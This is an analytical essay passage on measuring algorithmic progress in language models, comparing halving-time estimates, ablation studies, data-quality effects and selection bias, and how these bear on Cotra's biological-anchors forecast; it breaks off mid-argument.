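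### Evidence from late 2026

There seem to be no new measurements of the halving time since mid-2026. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, still cites a range of 3× to 60× a year from the earlier studies.

The closest thing to new evidence is a report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published on 5 November 2026 after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

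If capability grows faster but compute doesn't, better algorithms, data or post-training must be contributing more. But METR measured how fast scores rise, and converting that into a halving time requires a reliable value of k, which nobody has. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the result.

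## Do the measured gains come from new algorithms, larger scale or better data?

Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time implies that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. If better methods produced all of that gain, removing them should raise the compute back to its old level. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Removing every improvement they could test raised the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of less than ten.

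### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach's team trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak, and its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens, but 5.3 was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

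| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals inside the network | after each block | before each block | 1.87× |
| Rule for adjusting the network | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Keeping track of word order | sinusoidal encoding | rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Formula for the rescaling | layer norm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
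| Learning-rate schedule | earlier schedules | cosine decay | under 1.05× |

They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, because these are hard to train at small scale. Instead, they used other people's results to estimate a gain of about 2×. They also noticed that papers proposing a new method report much larger savings than later papers that only use it as a baseline.

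The compute savings from individual algorithmic improvements overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 3.55× saving for a modern Transformer over one built like the 2017 original, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the difference was only 1.33×. They found a similar gap between an LSTM and a modern Transformer, where the separate gains multiply to 21.7× but the measured gain is 7.9×. They attribute this to modern components working better together. An older component does more harm in a modern model than in an older one, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each invention contributed.

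These numbers may overstate the overlap. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×. Even so, combining compute multipliers like the ones Amodei describes will tend to overestimate the total gain.

### Gains that grow with scale

Since the small models recover so little of the 22,000×, Gundlach and colleagues looked for savings that show up only in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted each family with the curve

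loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α says how quickly extra compute helps. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve the removable part of its loss, the Transformer needs about 1,700 times more compute and the LSTM about 31,000 times more.

The two curves therefore pull apart. At a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute. At the stricter loss of 4.4, which takes the Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needs 29 times as much. Dividing one curve by the other gives the general rule:

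gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. This is a scale-dependent gain. A single number such as "the Transformer saves 8×" can't describe it without also stating the size of the run.

Most inventions gave roughly the same gain at any scale. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the gain from the changes between them depends little on scale. Switching from SGD to AdamW didn't change the exponent much either.

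The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed it using published scaling laws, without running experiments. Under the older Kaplan rule, the best use of 10²² FLOP is to train a model of about 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, it is to train a model of about 5 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens. The two rules give fairly similar results at smaller scales and diverge as compute grows.

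They then extended these results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352× gain, the Chinchilla rebalancing gives 3.7×, and everything else gives 2.6×, which is roughly the 2× from mixture-of-experts times the 1.33× from the components in the table. The combined gain is about 3,360×. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale.

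*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* arrives at a total about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000×. It suggests that better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small inventions could fill the gap. The paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a total of 6,930×, but a revision in November 2026 halved that figure, which doubled the gap.

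Ho and colleagues' 22,000× covers nine years, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as covering the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. A gain of 3,360× implies a halving time of about 11 months over eleven years, but about 9 months over nine years, which is close to the original eight.

### Progress compared with what?

When an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured halving time depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same recipe and about 4.2 times more compute each time, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for compute budgets. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year without any new algorithm, because that advantage grows with roughly the cube root of compute. Its advantage over ordinary "dense" Transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress measured against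 them is zero.

So a steady exponential gain over a fixed old method can occur without any improvement over current methods. This matters for any forecast that starts from 2020, when Transformers were already standard. Byrnes draws the stronger conclusion that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. He argues that if the field had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only scaled it up, Epoch AI's method would still have reported years of algorithmic progress.

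One reader of his essay doubted this because Ho and colleagues' dataset has many Transformers of different sizes from different years after 2018. If later Transformers had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should have found no progress after the switch. The objection is good in principle, and adding a time trend still improved the predictions when Ho and colleagues gave Transformers their own exponents, so something else was getting better too. But the reader acknowledged that compute and publication date rise together in the data, which makes the fit very noisy.

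### Extending the lines to 10²² FLOP

The largest runs in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with 10²² FLOP. On the published Transformer curve, the loss is 3.7 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.7 at 10²² FLOP.

The extrapolation is longer for LSTMs. Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300, so an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a well-balanced Transformer trained with 10²². The estimate therefore assumes that the LSTM line stays straight for at least seven orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Nobody is likely to check this, because it would mean training an obsolete design with more compute than PaLM used.

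In their sensitivity analysis, the total gain depends heavily on the slopes. When they widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the curve alone, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is the fairer test, because the second also moves the curve away from the measured losses. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× lies inside both ranges, but the experiments are also consistent with an estimate forty times smaller. In every variant, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the total.

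The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, so the main risk is a badly tuned model. Older LSTM recipes used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, matching that improvement through scale alone would take about eight times more compute, which is as large as the whole gap between LSTMs and Transformers at small scale. The LSTMs also had a single layer at every size. A single layer beat two in all the tests, but the best LSTM at 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have a different design. If better settings for large LSTMs exist, the 352× estimate is too high. On the other hand, both kinds of model trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which leaves out much of the Transformer's advantage on long texts.

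The Chinchilla factor also assumes that developers before 2022 followed the Kaplan rule exactly. Under that rule, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have had about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. The paper's formula gives an 11-fold saving for a model that followed the rule at this scale, while the same loss equation gives about a threefold saving for GPT-3 as built.

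Other errors run the opposite way. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts is too low and that the gain grows with scale. It cites one paper with a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and another with a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Either gain would fill most of the remaining gap, but the two results are badly inconsistent, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale.

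Anson Ho replied to the paper in February 2026, in the Epoch AI essay on software progress. He accepted its main point about his method, that much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a handful of inventions. But he called the extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the dependence on scale may itself change at larger scales, in which case small experiments can't establish it. After speaking to Gundlach, he had the impression that the team didn't have enough compute for bigger runs.

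Ho also thought that scale could not explain all of the gains. His best guess for current progress, counting post-training, is about 10× a year, and the first version of the paper accounts for only 2.23×. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, unlike an invention that helps only as compute grows.

### The case for data

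The best-known argument that the gains come from better data is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). It compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. Qwen3 is far better, though the two have nearly the same architecture and training methods. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions that resemble the benchmarks. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about material the benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

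Spending also suggests that better data contributes to the gains. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from AI laboratories. Laboratories presumably wouldn't pay that much for data that didn't help. But their spending doesn't show how much compute the data saves, and Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes". He proposed testing it by training an old recipe and a new recipe on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see which change matters more.

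Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves models. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

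With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by 12.0× over the six years, and better recipes cut it by 3.7×.

| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved | Per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 39 months |
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 20 months |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 18 months |

In the last row, changing both the recipe and the data saved only about 15× in compute, whereas independent savings would have multiplied to 44×. Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That may be true of scores, but the compute savings overlap about as much as those of the components that Gundlach and colleagues separated. Once a model has the new data, the new recipe adds only about another 25%.

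The split between data and recipes also depends on the test. The Pile came out after OpenWebText but did much worse, probably because it is full of patents, legal opinions and scientific papers that don't help with general multiple-choice questions. If the series had ended with the Pile, data progress would have looked negative. Patel and Han expect a programming benchmark would give very different numbers.

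The 12× figure also may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, claims that filtering helps at small scale but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, claims a 10× gain for its own best dataset but finds most common web datasets within 3× of one another. Training recipes probably matter more at the frontier than in the experiment behind the 12× figure, because much of the work on them has gone into keeping very large runs stable. But that experiment also leaves out synthetic data and expert-written examples, which Millidge thinks are the most important kinds of data.

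Distillation shows how large the gains from better data can be. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Epoch AI's essay treats distillation and synthetic data as the strongest evidence that better data drives the measured gains. Ho remained unsure that they explain those gains, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

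A disagreement in the comments on Byrnes's essay shows how hard it is to tell what caused a gain. A reader noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it used the outdated Kaplan scaling rule. The reader saw this as a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes for the other two. Either explanation fits the result, and nobody outside DeepMind can rerun Gopher on the other dataset to test them.

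Better data explains some of the measured rates better than others. The 22,000× gain was measured by perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, which training on exam questions does little to improve. Data can still affect perplexity, since a copy of GPT-3 improved sharply when its training text included Wikipedia. But scale-dependent inventions are the more natural explanation for the perplexity trend, and better data is the more natural explanation for the faster rates that Scher and others found on benchmarks since 2023.

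### Two attempts to cost GPT-2 again

In his nanochat example, Byrnes attributes a saving of about 40× over GPT-2 to better training methods and data, after setting aside the gains from hardware. He splits this into 5× for better learning algorithms and 8× for better data.

He estimated 8× because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational text, and the comparison uses tests of reasoning and knowledge. The 5× is consistent with his view that learning algorithms other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule have improved less than tenfold since 2018. Over seven years it comes to 1.26× a year, almost the same as Patel and Han's 1.24× for recipes. But the 5× and the 8× are guesses too. Karpathy's code is public, so anyone could test them by training nanochat on the kind of data GPT-2 used.

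*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, March 2026) analyses the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, volunteers have competed in the speedrun to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Everyone uses the same data, and the organisers publish the code and training curves for each record. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind every record and found that almost all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP. Faster software gave only about a 1.1× speedup, so the speedrun results are a reasonable measure of algorithmic progress.

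The total gain is roughly 30×. The baseline copies the design of GPT-2, which came out in 2019, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026 and gets about 1.6× a year at fixed data and model size, a halving time of around 17 months. The records all date from 2024 onwards, however, and over the contest's own two years 30× would be more than 5× a year. Seven years seems the better choice, since the contestants could start with ideas that other researchers had published since 2019. But they tuned their methods to one small model and one target, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

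Gundlach compares the speedrun's 1.6× a year with his earlier experiments. The first version of that paper found a gain of 155× at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.58× a year over 2012 to 2023. He calls the match suspiciously close, and it does look like a coincidence. Nearly all of the 155× comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which happened before the speedrun's starting point. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the experiments give a gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.77×. The rate for the 155× also depends on the dates chosen. Forethought counts it from 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of 13 months, compared with Gundlach's 18.

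Adding better data raises the speedrun's total gain from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year. Gundlach is less sure of this part because it relies on scattered information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. OpenAI probably trained on the same text about ten times, and modern replications of GPT-2 need far fewer tokens partly because they train on each page only once. He thinks better text alone, for the same amount of text, gave about 2× to 4×, and the rest came from using data more sensibly. This made him more doubtful that most progress comes from data.

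Repeated training data can't easily explain Patel and Han's 12×, though. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a well-balanced model needs around 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so their models didn't need to reuse any. The choice of benchmark may explain some of the difference. Much of the evidence on GPT-2 comes from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and FineWeb-Edu may resemble it more closely than the Reddit-linked pages in OpenWebText do. Gundlach finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

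## Why do the estimates stay so uncertain?

Ho and colleagues gave the eight-month halving time a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months in their March 2024 preprint, and a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months in the conference version later that year. The range for the annual efficiency gain widened from 1.8–5.3× to 1.5–64×. The uncertainty grew by more than these ranges suggest, because a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data.

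For the conference version, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and pooled a more varied set of equations. The preprint had pooled the ten combinations of equation and regularisation strength that predicted best, so the same equation could count several times with slightly different strengths. The conference version counted each equation once and included some that predicted less well.

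The two abstracts also quote different estimates. The range of 5 to 14 months comes from the preferred equation alone, and 2 to 22 months comes from the pooled estimate. The table compares estimates of the same kind, in months.

| Estimate | Preprint (95%) | Conference version (95%) | Conference version (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
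| Pooled equations | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint's pooled interval was already wide, so most of the apparent widening comes from quoting the pooled interval. But the preferred equation's interval also widened. Its slow end barely moved, while its fast end fell from a halving time of 4.5 months to 2.4, which raises the implied gain from 6× to 32× a year. Pooling can't affect a single equation, so the corrected data probably explain this change. The ends of these intervals are also rough, because Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 resamples, so each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three refits.

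*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses the older interval for language models, 4.5 to 14.3 months, to simulate whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

### What the data lack

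To estimate a rate from published models, researchers need each model's release date, some measure of its ability, and its training compute, which developers often don't disclose. The 2024 study used model size and dataset size instead, but for around 100 models, Ho and colleagues didn't know how many times the developers had run through the training data. When they counted repeated passes with diminishing returns, the halving time was 5.8 months (a gain of about 4× a year) if they assumed a single pass for those models, and 3.4 months (more than 11× a year) if they left those models out.

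The gap is worse for post-training, where almost no compute figures are public. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho writes that no existing estimate fully captures post-training improvements. The main figure he knows of is 3× per year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls the figure an informal estimate and doesn't explain it.

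Measures of ability also stop distinguishing between models that reach full marks. The combined scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 avoids this problem except at the top, where few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

Perplexity lasted longer than most measures, but researchers haven't always computed it in the same way. Several choices about testing change perplexity by at least the 10% or so that a year of algorithmic progress is worth:

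- Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words cut one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, with no change to its design. That is worth more than three years of progress.
- Undoing some odd formatting in WikiText-103 improved perplexity by about 10%.
- Evaluators move a window along the test text, and bigger steps save compute but leave the model with less preceding text for some predictions. This can raise perplexity by about 10%.

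Such differences only add noise if they are scattered at random across the years, but if everyone changes method at about the same time, the change shows up in the fit as progress. Ho and colleagues think the switch to parts of words may have exaggerated the gains around the time of the first GPT. Larger steps have the opposite effect, because developers of large models adopted them to save money. The team judged that changes in testing could not explain a 10% fall every year, which seems right for the whole period but less certain for any stretch of two or three years.

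### Compute and time rise together

Even with better data, the rate of algorithmic progress would be hard to estimate precisely, because it is a ratio between the effect of a year and the effect of extra compute, and both are uncertain.

Suppose a year of better methods, at fixed compute, adds 0.45 points to some capability score, give or take 0.2. Suppose ten times the compute, with fixed methods, adds 1.0 points, give or take 0.3. The annual factor is then

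10^(0.45 / 1.0) ≈ 2.8

which is a halving time of eight months. If a year is really worth 0.25 points and the tenfold increase in compute 1.3, the factor is about 1.6 and the halving time 19 months. If they are worth 0.65 and 0.7, the factor is 8.5 and the halving time is under four months. The error is lopsided, because the ratio grows quickly as the effect of compute shrinks.

The two errors are linked because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so both errors can easily be large and in opposite directions. The data show fairly clearly how fast scores rise in total, but much less clearly how much of the rise comes from methods and how much from compute. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year, all three rows below predict the same rise of 1.05 points a year.

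| Points from a year of better methods | Points from tenfold compute | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.5× |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.8× |
| 0.65 | 0.67 | 9× |

An analyst who gives too much credit to time gives too little to compute, and both errors push the ratio in the same direction. Analysts can distinguish the rows only by using models that depart from the trend, such as a recent model trained with little compute or an old one trained with a lot.

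The 2024 study's estimate is uncertain because it depends on the ratio of two imprecisely measured coefficients. In the conference version, the yearly gain from better use of data is 0.038, with a 90% interval of 0.017 to 0.082, and the exponent for the amount of data is 0.030, with an interval of 0.020 to 0.050. Dividing opposite ends of the two intervals and exponentiating gives anything from 1.4× to 60× a year. That is roughly the published range for the pooled estimate, though this calculation is much cruder.

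Halving times also make the uncertainty look strange. When Ho and colleagues left out the Transformers, about half the data remained, and the preprint's central estimate was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed was rising. As progress slows to nothing, the halving time grows without limit, and when progress turns slightly negative, the halving time jumps to a large negative number. The interval therefore includes a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, and excludes halving times of many years, which would mean very slow progress. Reporting an interval for the growth rate would avoid this.

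### Whitfill's objection

In the 2024 equation, all models released on the same date have algorithms of the same quality. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic couldn't have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, and that neither could have had better ones than a university laboratory.

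Whitfill added a term for these differences. To keep the algebra short, he looked only at data, as if model size were unlimited, and set the irreducible loss to zero:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(D) − β_year × t − β × ε

Here D is the amount of training data, t is the date, and ε is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. The fit leaves out ε, which biases the estimate if ε is related to D. They probably are related, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests.

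The bias can run in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes the benefit of those methods to scale. β is then too high and β_year too low, so the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too slow. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate by training larger models, the fit understates the benefit of scale and the estimated rate is too fast. Whitfill gives the example of a company that can already release the leading model with a modest amount of data and so has no reason to use more. He proved that, under mild conditions, the bias in the estimated rate always has the opposite sign to the correlation between D and ε.

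He didn't claim to know which case holds, and the answer may differ between datasets. The 2024 study mixes small academic models with models from rich companies, which probably had better methods as well as more compute. That would make its estimated rate too slow. Estimates based on recent leading models include Grok 3, which may have had more compute but worse methods, and that would make their rates too fast.

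To estimate how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated models with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The fit found 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. If these are continuous growth rates, the true halving time was 18 months and the fits gave 50 and 9 months respectively. A field with an 18-month halving time could therefore produce an estimate close to the one the 2024 study published. Whitfill warned that the size of the bias depends on how much he let laboratories differ, which he had to choose.

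He also roughly estimated the actual bias, which is the source of the claim that progress could be nine times slower. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, while the preprint's fitted value is about 0.04. If the fitted β is nine times too small, the growth rate is nine times too high. An eight-month halving time would become six years, and growth of 2.8× a year would become about 1.1×.

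Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and it is much weaker than the rest of his note. The 0.37 comes from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, where it applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. The 2024 equation has no irreducible part, so its exponent must describe the whole loss, which falls much more slowly. With an exponent of 0.37 and no irreducible part, a hundredfold increase in data would cut a loss of 5 to 0.9, but Gundlach's team estimated that no model could get below 1.9 on their web text.

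The conference version allows a better comparison. Its fitted exponents imply that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Kaplan and colleagues, who also ran experiments with fixed methods and used a formula without a floor, found −0.048. This agreement doesn't rule out selection bias, but it removes most of the reason to think the bias is ninefold. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap with Hoffmann, which is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two scaling laws have similar slopes. They doubt that the missing floor matters, because adding one barely changed their exponents. But that fit estimated the floor for WikiText-103 as zero, so it was a weak test of whether a floor matters.

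Whitfill's main point still holds, because no fit to published models can show how ε and D are related. Ho has accepted it, writing in Epoch AI's essay that his assumption of equal quality was "clearly false" and calling Whitfill's note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Ho's best guess

The essay also surveys estimates for pre-training, whose error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho attributes this wide range mainly to the shortage of good data and secondarily to the methods, which he sorts into two kinds. Some researchers fit an explicit equation, as in the 2024 study, and get a wrong answer if the equation is wrong. Others fit lines to record-setting models, as Scher did, which assumes less but leaves very few points per line. In the 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to any capability band with three such models.

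Ho won't endorse a precise figure such as 3× a year, but he thinks "several times per year" is defensible because different methods give fast rates and companies report similar ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher and the Epoch AI team used many of the same compute estimates, and all the methods rely on models whose developers chose how much compute to use. If selection bias raises one estimate, it may well raise the others.

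His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That is a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range of about 2 to 12 months. He says he might give a different guess on another day. The eight-month figure is inside his interval but towards the slow end.

Ho tests the guess of 10× a year by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, which seems crazy to him because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and gains that depend on scale might help explain the figure. It might also be too high, because progress may have reached 10× a year only in the last few years. Ho is unsure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training.

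### What more data would fix

Random error shrinks as the number of models grows, but slowly when compute and date are closely linked. The standard error for the effect of compute is roughly proportional to

1 / (s × √n)

where n is the number of models and s is how widely their compute, on a logarithmic scale, scatters around its trend over time. If s is half as large, the same precision takes four times as many models. A hundred more typical models would therefore help less than a few deliberately odd ones, such as old designs trained with a modern budget. If developers disclosed their training compute and the number of passes over the data, researchers wouldn't have to guess those numbers. Running the same tests in the same way on every model that is still available would remove most of the differences in evaluation.

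Much larger datasets are possible. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026, 2,000 of which they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the top scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted these estimates to earlier models and checked them on later ones. The estimates held up well on four benchmarks, with a coverage error under 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the top scores for a given amount of compute kept rising.

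The stable boundary may understate algorithmic progress on those four benchmarks, because the curve levels off at high scores and a benchmark near its ceiling can show little improvement. The 7,000 checkpoints also probably come from far fewer pre-training runs, since developers often release many versions of one model. Taken at face value, the boundary means little algorithmic progress, which is hard to reconcile with several-fold gains every year. The study makes the estimate for each benchmark more precise, but it doesn't establish which benchmark to use.

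Selection bias doesn't shrink with more data. Whitfill's formula gives the error that would remain even with an infinitely large dataset. In his simulation with a correlation of −0.5, adding more models of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around an estimate of about 93%, when the true value is 45%.

A wrong equation causes a similar problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. Whatever the equation gets wrong about compute ends up in the residual. In the paper's extreme example, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. If compute stayed at some level T, capability would stall at T², however good the algorithms became. Someone who fitted the usual equation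 while compute budgets were growing could find steady algorithmic progress and wrongly expect it to continue after the budgets stopped growing. More models from the same period would reveal the mistake only if some were recent and had very little compute. The estimate would still depend on which older method was used for comparison.

Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed laboratories' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage may not qualify, because it could also push researchers towards more efficient methods. Experiments avoid this problem and also supply the missing comparisons, such as how GPT-4 would have done with ten times the compute and the methods of its day. But they are expensive, and those that Gundlach's team and Patel and Han have run so far are at least thousands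 of times smaller than GPT-3's training run.

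## Do the measured and assumed rates describe the same quantity?

The measured and assumed rates only partly describe the same quantity. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by picking a score that models have already reached and working out how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Cotra needed to estimate how far the compute required for a model that nobody had trained would fall below what it would have taken in 2020.

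| | Measured halving times | Halving times in the biological anchors report |
|---|---|---|
| Target | a score on ImageNet, a perplexity, or an average of benchmarks | one model whose running copies would together transform the economy |
| Has anyone reached it? | yes, before the measurement begins | no |
| Starting point | AlexNet in 2012, or language models from the early 2010s | the algorithms of 2020 |
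| Training compute | about 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, mostly under 10²² for language models | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has a notation that makes the last row precise. Gundlach and colleagues write f(C) for the factor by which a new method beats an old one when the old one uses C FLOP, so the new method gets the same result with C/f(C). If a transformative model would take R FLOP with 2020 methods, then with the methods of a later year it takes

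R / f(R)

Cotra therefore needed f at 10²⁸ FLOP or more, but every study has measured it at a much smaller C. If f is the same at every scale, the difference doesn't matter. Otherwise, even an accurate measurement could be the wrong number for the forecast.

The 2020 starting point is also a little vague. Epoch AI and Cotra both describe it as the compute needed with 2020 architectures and algorithms. But when Cotra explains how her long-horizon anchor could fail, she also allows for optimisation techniques that researchers could design "in a few years of effort". A study of published models would count those techniques as progress after 2020, so applying a measured rate from 2020 onwards may count some of that work twice.

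### Are the measured rates too fast for a general model?

Cotra assumed slower progress than the measured rates because researchers optimise directly for benchmarks, and because a transformative model might need progress in several partly independent areas. Since then, general language models have improved at many tasks at once, which tests both reasons.

The evidence so far goes against the argument that separate areas need separate breakthroughs. If programming, mathematics and exam questions each needed their own, progress on all of them together should be slower than progress on one benchmark. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study put 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, faster than the eight-month halving time for perplexity alone. This doesn't prove that one idea helps everywhere, because a model's scores also rise together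 when its developers give it more compute, and developers can tune post-training for each area separately. The benchmarks are also tests for language models, so they don't measure progress in motor control, one of Cotra's examples.

Cotra's draft gives a reason to expect general progress. She thought language modelling was probably an important sub-skill for many transformative tasks, and several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might take most of the training compute. In her example of a model that handles customer service calls, learning to write vaguely sensible English would be a significant part of the work. If prediction takes most of the compute, perplexity is close to the right measure. Yet she assumed a halving time of three years for the short-horizon anchor, where this view fits best, because she thought that anchor left less room for improvement.

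Some of her argument survives as a limit. Suppose prediction takes 90% of the compute and becomes ten times cheaper, while the remaining 10% goes on some skill that doesn't improve at all. The total saving is

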